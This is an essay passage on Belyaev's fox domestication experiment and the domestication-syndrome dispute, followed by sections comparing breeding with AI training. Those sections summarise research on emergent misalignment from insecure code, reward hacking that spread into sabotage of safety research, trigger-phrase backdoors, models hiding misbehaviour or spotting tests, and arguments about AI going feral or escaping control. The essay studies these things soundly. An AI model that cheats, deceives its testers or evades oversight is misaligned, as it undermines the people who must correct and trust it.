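In later years the experimenters typically bred from only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females, which gives an average selection intensity of about 1.75. They estimated that 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reaction to people was genetic. If all of that was additive, the breeder's equation predicts a shift of 0.35 × 1.75, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Ten generations at that rate would produce a shift of six standard deviations, so tameness could have increased this quickly without any new mutations.

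The experimenters also tried to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. They did not train the foxes, and most lived in cages with only brief human contact. A calm mother might still make her pups calm by the way she raised them, so in the early 1960s the team gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between females that reacted differently to people. These experiments make it hard to attribute the foxes' tameness to their mothers' behaviour.

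Other traits began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations. Some foxes had patches of white fur, often a star on the face, and later some had floppy ears or rolled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, the experimenters also saw shorter legs and tails and misaligned jaws. Most of these traits remained rare, occurring in from a few foxes per hundred to a few per 10,000. Trut writes that commercial herds had some of these traits too, but no more than a tenth as often.

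### Comparing selected and unselected foxes

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues collected the published frequencies of these traits and looked for evidence that the traits predated the experiment.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Recorded earlier in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
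| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears have the weakest support as a side effect of selection. The figures count pups whose ears were still floppy after three weeks, and those ears may not have stayed floppy into adulthood. Even in herds of 10,000 foxes each, the reported rates would give 23 cases in one herd and 17 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

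For white patches and curled tails, a gap of 12% to 1% is far too large to come from counting too few foxes. But a curled tail may not be a separate trait from friendliness. Foxes normally let their tails hang and raise them when excited, so a fox may hold its tail up because it is excited to see people. Selection would still have caused the change, but as part of the friendliness Belyaev wanted.

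The evidence on skulls conflicts. Trut reports that the tame foxes tended to have shorter, wider snouts than a control group, while Lord and colleagues cite measurements that did not distinguish the selected foxes. Both could be true if the two groups differed slightly on average but overlapped a great deal.

### The founders came from fur farms

Belyaev's founding foxes descended from animals that Canadians had begun breeding for fur on Prince Edward Island in the late nineteenth century, although popular accounts often claim that he turned wild foxes into doglike ones in ten generations. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the industry, supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Trut's own article states that the founders were farm foxes and already tamer than wild ones, and a 1922 photograph shows Frank holding a silver fox in his arms. Belyaev added to the confusion by calling his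 unselected animals "wild controls".

Genetic evidence supports this history. The University of Illinois' *Genetic patterns of world’s farmed, domesticated foxes revealed via historical deep-dive* describes a study led by Halie Rando of mitochondrial DNA from ten captive populations in North America and Eurasia. All ten came from wild North American foxes, and the researchers found no Eurasian ancestry. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to offspring, so this method could miss a Eurasian male ancestor.

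Fox farmers had also selected for calmness before Belyaev began. Many of the first captive foxes were so stressed that they died or killed their young, so the farmers bred from those that coped. Selection in captivity can be severe. Of the 50 wild river otters that Trut's group caught, only eight contributed offspring to the next generation.

Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears. This disproves the claim that selection for tameness created these traits from nothing, but it could still have made them more common. Lord and colleagues accept this in principle, since their test allows a trait to predate the selection if it then becomes common quickly. White patches did predate the experiment, but that doesn't explain why they were 12 times as common in the selected herd.

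### Inbreeding, drift and bias

Trut gives two reasons for rejecting inbreeding as the cause. The first is that the herd's inbreeding coefficient stayed between 0.02 and 0.07. This is the chance that a fox's two copies of a gene both came from the same copy in an ancestor. She concludes that there was only a 2 to 7% chance that a fox with a new trait acquired it through inbreeding.

That conclusion is wrong for rare recessive traits. Suppose 1% of all copies of a gene are faulty. If foxes mate at random, one in 10,000 inherits two faulty copies. With an inbreeding coefficient of 0.07, about eight in 10,000 do, and inbreeding accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the cases. Modest inbreeding could therefore explain some of the rarest traits.

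Trut's second, better reason is that some of the traits are not recessive, and inbreeding doesn't make a dominant trait more common. For example, a gene that Belyaev named *Star* causes white patches, and a single copy affects a fox's pigment cells, so inbreeding is a poor explanation for the spread of the patches.

Lord and colleagues consider drift more likely. Small groups of animals founded the Canadian farms, then the Russian industry, then Belyaev's herd, and each time a variant could have become more or less common by chance. There was also no replicate of the herd selected for tameness.

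Drift does not change a variant's frequency on average, so after the experiment began, drift alone had at most a one-in-twelve chance of ever making a particular variant 12 times as common, however small the herd. If *Star* started at about the frequency now seen in unselected foxes, drift is therefore an unlikely explanation for its spread when *Star* is considered on its own. But people noticed *Star* because it had spread. If the founders carried a dozen rare variants with visible effects, it would not be surprising for one of them to spread this far by chance.

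Severe drift is also less likely because, according to the University of Illinois account, the Novosibirsk populations were among the most genetically diverse captive populations. Rando attributes this diversity to careful pedigree records and planned breeding.

The commercial herd used for comparison might also be a misleading baseline for coat colour, because fur farmers breed foxes partly for their coats. The experimenters could also see a fox's markings when they scored its behaviour, and they knew which traits Belyaev expected. Lord and colleagues warn that this could have unconsciously biased the scores or the choice of parents. Hiding the markings from assessors, for example in films of the foxes' behaviour, could avoid this.

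### The neural crest explanation

Even a real correlation needs an explanation. In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the correlation arises from the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that migrate through the body and form many tissues. They defended the idea against its critics in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained* (2021).

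According to *The neural crest cell hypothesis* (Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright, 2021), neural crest cells form pigment cells, much of the front of the head, most of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and the cells at the centre of the adrenal glands that release adrenaline in response to a threat. Under the hypothesis, selection for tameness favours animals whose neural crest develops slightly less well. They have a weaker alarm response, and because fewer neural crest cells reach the skin and face, they also tend to have white patches and smaller jaws.

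Research on the *Star* variant provides some support. Trut and a colleague found that in embryos with the variant, the cells that would become pigment cells reached certain areas about two days late, which may kill them. This explains how a fox gets a white patch, but not why tame foxes have more of them.

The hormone evidence is also indirect. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. But corticosteroids come from the outer layer of the adrenal gland, which the neural crest does not form, so a change in the neural crest could affect them only indirectly.

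If the hypothesis is right, tameness and white patches should go together in individual animals. Lord and colleagues found no report that the foxes with white patches were tamer than others in the same herd. When researchers crossed rats they had selected for tameness, the offspring did not inherit white spotting and reduced fear together. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* reports that a dog's pigmentation did not predict its level of cortisol, a corticosteroid. These results count against a strong general link, though a weaker one could exist in foxes.

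*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes the shared features to the way domestication disrupts reproduction. Even if that is right about other animals, it would still need testing in the foxes.

### The dispute over the domestication syndrome

Several researchers rejected Lord and colleagues' conclusion that the domestication syndrome lacks good evidence in animals generally. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins, but argues that their criteria are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. The paper proposes defining the syndrome by those features alone, whether or not selection for tameness caused them.

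In their reply, *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson point out that many comparisons behind such lists use the wrong baseline. One study of brain size compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses. Another compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. They add that researchers have rarely worked out how much two populations would differ without domestication, so nobody knows how large a difference needs explaining.

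The disagreement is partly about definitions. A list of common features may be useful for describing domestic animals even if each feature has its own cause. But a breeder can't conclude from such a list that selecting for tameness will produce floppy ears.

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with the fox experiment by starting with a wild species and selecting in both directions. Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, did this with the wild ancestor of the chicken. They bred one line for high fear of people and another for low fear over eight generations, then crossed the lines and mapped the genes involved. They report that selection for tameness acted on some of the same parts of the genome that are associated with changes in brain composition under domestication. This supports a genetic link between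 tameness and the brain, but it isn't evidence about ears or coats.

The Novosibirsk institute also has a line of foxes bred for aggression. University of Illinois researchers sequenced the genomes of ten foxes from each of the tame, aggressive and ordinary farm populations and found 103 regions that differed. They believe some of these regions affect behaviour. Genetic drift would also make the populations differ, so some of the regions may have nothing to do with tameness.

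None of this undermines the claim that selection made the foxes tamer. The tame foxes also develop fear later, at nine weeks or more instead of six, and have lower stress hormone levels, but these differences are probably part of how tameness works. Earlier breeding is probably connected with tameness too. An early report from the experiment found that calmer foxes bred earlier, and that those that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. White patches did spread through the population, but the cause is unexplained, and there is little evidence that selection affected the ears.

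### Training on insecure code

Researchers can meet these standards more easily with language models, because they can copy the starting model exactly and train it repeatedly. Soubki and colleagues, for example, trained some of their arithmetic models without any suggestions. They also used the same problems for every version in a set of runs, so the differences between versions did not come from the problems.

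*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, is the best-known test of an unexpected side effect in language models. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, and on eight selected questions it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some answers it praised the idea of AI ruling over people, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

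That baseline shows that something in the training caused the change, and the control datasets narrow down what it was. Models trained on secure code gave essentially no harmful answers to the eight questions, so training on code was not enough. Training on insecure code was not enough either. Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on a dataset with the same flawed code in which the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The change apparently came from the combination of insecure code and a user who had not asked for it.

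Betley and colleagues repeated the training on insecure code ten times and each control six times, so an unlucky run can't explain the result. The 20% figure does depend on the questions, since the rate was about 6% on a wider set the researchers had fixed in advance.

These models learned by imitating examples, so the experiment doesn't show that selection by a reward can have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested that in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it also began to cooperate with malicious requests, reason about harmful goals and sometimes try to sabotage AI safety research.

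When the researchers prevented the cheating, wider misconduct did not develop, which is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the misconduct. As with the foxes, the starting stock matters. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

### Correcting the trait

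When breeders end the selection that caused a side effect, the side effect may only stop getting worse or partly reverse, as with the silversides, which regained only part of their lost length. Breeders can also select against the side effect, as dairy breeders did when they added fertility to their indexes. If tameness and white patches come from separate genes, a breeder could cross the tame foxes with ordinary ones and keep the tame grandchildren that have no white patches.

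The equivalent for a language model is further training on good behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that had become misaligned. However, a correction can appear more complete than it is. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. These models gave harmful answers about half the time when the phrase was present but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so tests that left it out would have missed the problem.

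MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar problem in a model with no planted phrase. They gave their misaligned model ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers people prefer in conversations. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better. A developer therefore needs to test a correction in situations unlike those used to make it.

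Another method, inoculation prompting, changes what the model learns from the bad behaviour instead of correcting the model later. During training, the developer adds an instruction saying that the behaviour is acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, telling the model it was allowed to cheat on the coding tasks reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90%.

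The likely reason, suggested by the security-class dataset, is that rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions also rewards it for defying people, which it may learn to do elsewhere. If the instructions permit cheating, the same answer is not defiant.

The inoculated models still cheated on the coding tasks more than 99% of the time in training, and between a tenth and a quarter of the wider misconduct remained. The developer also has to know about a behaviour to write an instruction permitting it, so inoculation offers little protection against a flaw in the reward that nobody has found. When the developer can find the flaw, repairing the tasks is better, because it deals with both the cheating and the misconduct that follows from it.

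## Judging how far evidence from breeding applies to AI training

Repeated training runs can show what caused a side effect in a language model, but such experiments are recent and few. Breeders have a much longer record. How much AI developers can learn from it depends on how similar breeding and training are. That question is part of a wider dispute about whether evolution is a good guide to AI.

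### The argument from natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to pursue aims that nobody gave it. Their argument in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with squirrels, which hide nuts by instinct, without knowing that this helps them pass on their genes. Planning for winter would take a far more sophisticated brain, and the squirrels' ancestors had to survive many winters without one.

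A liking for sugar led our ancestors to nourishing food, but now it leads people to sweets. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people reproduce, yet people want food and friendship for their own sake and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training works like natural selection, by strengthening whichever mechanism most easily produces the rewarded behaviour. In their view, a superintelligent AI would then act on an odd collection of urges and cause human extinction as a side effect.

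As an example from current AI, they suggest that chatbots have acquired something like an urge to flatter, when a developer would have wanted them to help. But flattery is weak evidence for this argument, because the chatbots were trained on users' ratings, which rewarded it. The game-playing agent that ran past the moved coin is a closer parallel, since its reward was for the coin alone.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

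*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the premise that evolution selected humans for reproduction as such. Its example is a breeder who prefers light-coloured moths. Suppose one gene affects colour, and 36 of 100 moths have two copies of the light variant, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder keeps all 36 moths with two copies, 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none, and each contributes 100 eggs or sperm. The 120 copies of the light variant become 5,400, or 45 for each original copy, and the 80 copies of the dark variant become 2,600, or 32.5 each. The breeder was selecting for light colour, and these two figures, the variants' fitnesses, measure how strong that selection was.

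In nature, the traits that selection favours keep changing. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities until the air cleared and light moths regained the advantage. On this view, people still have most of the desires that evolution selected, including a desire for children, and they have always weighed that desire against others. A developer who rewards the same thing throughout training might therefore get a result that matches what was rewarded more closely than evolution did.

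In a reply published with the essay, a reader objects that cause and effect run in opposite directions in breeding and natural selection. A breeder chooses a colour and then decides which moths survive, whereas in nature survival determines which colour spreads, so it is reasonable to call survival the target. The reader adds that the behaviour favoured by reinforcement learning can also change. A tactic that beats a weak Go-playing program stops working once the program's opponents learn to defend against it. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic task, copying suggestions likewise stops helping once the model can do the sums.

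In the exchange that followed, both sides accepted that a drive selected for one effect may have a different effect in new conditions. They disagreed about whether the resulting behaviour would probably be unrecognizably far from what the designer intended. Breeding provides plenty of evidence for the point of agreement, but it can't settle the disagreement because no breeder has produced an animal that could remake its surroundings as thoroughly as people have.

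### The comparison with dogs

Another answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers choose the texts and tasks a model learns from and decide what to reward, much as dog breeders decided where dogs lived and which ones had puppies. Dogs turned out fairly well judged by how they get on with people, which is a better standard than whether they can reproduce successfully in every possible environment, since nobody bred them for that. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

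Even people who find the evidence from breeding reassuring worry that a superintelligent dog might love its owners and still prefer to replace them with better ones. Analogies also can't replace experiments on models, because a little narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, which seldom happens with people's characters.

How well dogs turned out also depends on which traits we count. Selective breeding made dogs friendly, but it also produced Bulldogs that struggle to breathe. A dog that bites reveals its fault at once, usually to someone who can restrain it, but a very capable AI may not.

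### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) use dog breeding to answer Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI. His argument relies on three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets all three and has often produced meek, obedient animals. The conditions are therefore not enough to show that AI will become selfish. Whether it does depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. In this sense, a population is domesticated as long as people decide which members reproduce, and it goes feral when they lose that control.

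Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could select its systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves without supervision could be a grave danger. They leave aside the separate worry that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a later version of Boudry's case, objects that this worry rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

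In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they find the comparison with livestock less comforting. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape.

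The contrast is too simple, because people who bred from tame animals and killed dangerous ones were selecting for control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives chess computers as a counterexample, since they now far surpass human players but haven't become harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that writes code and uses the internet can use its abilities in many more ways, so the example is weak evidence about such agents.

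Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about how close AI is to going feral. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful ones leave more descendants, as a step in that direction. Boudry answers that people still set the benchmarks that determine which agents succeed. He seems to be right, but a domesticated system can still be selected on a bad criterion. One of those benchmarks is SWE-bench, the source of the 500 programming tasks in which OpenAI later found serious faults. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems.

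### Random variation and computed gradients

Neither side of this dispute says much about individual traits, and for those the details of the two processes matter more than the label. In breeding, mutation and mating produce variation regardless of what the breeder wants. A language model's answers also vary partly at random, but the training program then calculates the gradient, which is the set of directions to adjust the parameters in to make the better-scoring answers more probable.

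AI training should produce fewer traits by chance than breeding does. Genetic drift can spread a rare variant through a small herd, whereas a long training run averages over millions of answers. But gradient updates don't prevent correlated changes, because the same parameters affect many kinds of answer, much as one gene can affect several traits. The hostility that GPT-4o developed after training on insecure code looks like a correlated change, since Betley and colleagues observed it repeatedly.

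The gradient also makes a known fault easier to correct. Training on a few hundred examples restored good behaviour in OpenAI's misaligned model, while the silversides recovered slowly and only partly.

### How much a score reveals

Training uses far more information than breeding when a model learns by imitation, because the example specifies every word. The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, even though it also adjusts billions of parameters at once. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no choice, and so does deciding whether to keep or reject a chicken. The mark doesn't identify which feature of the answer led to it, so training reinforces the useless features along with the useful ones.

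The main difference between breeding and AI training is the number of selection decisions. Over 56 generations, the Virginia experimenters made at most about 14,000 decisions to keep or reject birds in their heavy line. DeepSeek-AI scored about 5.3 million answers in one run. More scores make it easier to separate a useful habit from one that merely accompanies it, which should make unintended traits less likely. But more scores help only if the two habits sometimes occur separately, and only with traits that affect the score. The readability of the reasoning, for example, did not affect DeepSeek-AI's scores.

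### Speed

A side effect can develop much faster in a model than in a flock that produces one generation a year. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

Fast training leaves developers less time to notice a trait before it reaches the public, as happened with OpenAI's flattering update. It also makes testing and correction faster, because a developer can repeat a training run several times, while the fox experiment never included a second tame population. Speed therefore increases the risk mainly when a developer doesn't use some of the time saved for checks.

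### What the next generation inherits

A chick gets half its genes from each parent and none of what its parents learned. A new version of a model can start with every parameter of the old one, including the changes that training made. Mating sometimes separates a useful gene variant from a harmful one near it, but copying a model keeps both good and bad changes, so a side effect is likely to persist until further training removes it. A company can, however, store an exact copy of a model and return to it, while a breeder can return to an earlier flock only if somebody has kept it alive, as the University of Alberta did.

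AI traits can also spread when one company adopts another's methods. Boudry and Friederich expect this to weaken natural selection by mixing the lines of descent. But it could spread a fault widely, as when the pig stress variant reached five breeds, apparently from a common source.

### Whether the learner can understand the aim

Probably the best reason to hope that training will produce fewer unintended traits than breeding does is that a language model has learned from a great deal of text about helpfulness before anyone rewards it for being helpful. The reward could then reinforce that concept itself, whereas a dog's genes can't contain the concept of a good companion.

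*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* objects that ratings don't clearly distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they were helped. A model could understand both aims and learn to pursue either. GPT-4o flattered its users despite OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy.

Experiments suggest that a model's understanding of its training examples can make side effects worse or better. Training on insecure code made models hostile only when the users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, so the models apparently responded to what providing it implied about the assistant. Inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behavior during training, presumably reduces side effects for the same reason. Breeding has no equivalent, because a hen's daughters would peck just as hard whether or not the breeder approved of pecking. It therefore offers no guide to the size of either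 effect.

### Whether the learner can recognise a test

Unlike a hen whose eggs are being counted, a language model may be able to tell from its instructions that it is in a test, and behave differently elsewhere. This makes unintended traits more likely to survive selection. So far, much of the evidence is indirect. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues only partly corrected behaved differently in different situations, but that doesn't show that it knew when it was in a test.

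Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, and reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a released model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

But selection can favour concealment in something that has no plans or interests, as it did in the barnyard grass that mimics rice. The models in Baker and colleagues' study that learned to hide their misbehaviour may be a similar case. Boudry also argues that companies select against deception by retraining the models that show it, but companies can do this only when they detect the deception.

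Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for millennia, selecting visible traits without understanding the genetics. He is right, but by selecting visibly lean pigs, breeders also spread a variant that killed some of the pigs. If a model fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Even that many tests will not reveal a failure that never occurs in anything that looks like a test.

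### Mathematics and warnings

The covariance in the Price equation applies exactly to training, because the equation is true by definition. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation for living things, then models AI programs that design their own successors. In this model, people decide how much computing power each program gets. Average success need not rise over time, because a successful program may design poor successors.

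Harris also shows that if usefulness and deception both add to a program's success, selection favours both. For example, a program with 5 points of usefulness and 3 of deception would get more computing power than an honest one with 7 points of usefulness. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs could then no longer gain computing power by misleading human judges, but they could still exploit a faulty test, as GenProg did with its empty lists. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems.

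*How evolution learns to generalise* compares a population that can no longer adapt to new conditions with a model that has fitted its training examples too closely. Adding noise and penalizing complexity can help in both cases. This agrees with the finding that moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the game-playing agent.

The numbers for AI training have to come from measurements of models, because a genetic correlation measured in cows doesn't apply to models. Robertson's limit on the total response to selection doesn't apply either, because models don't breed.

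Particular side effects of breeding can justify testing AI systems for similar problems, but they can't predict the results. For example, the deaths among hens selected in single cages are a good reason to test AI agents in groups before releasing them, but the 89% death rate can't be used to estimate how often those agents will harm one another.
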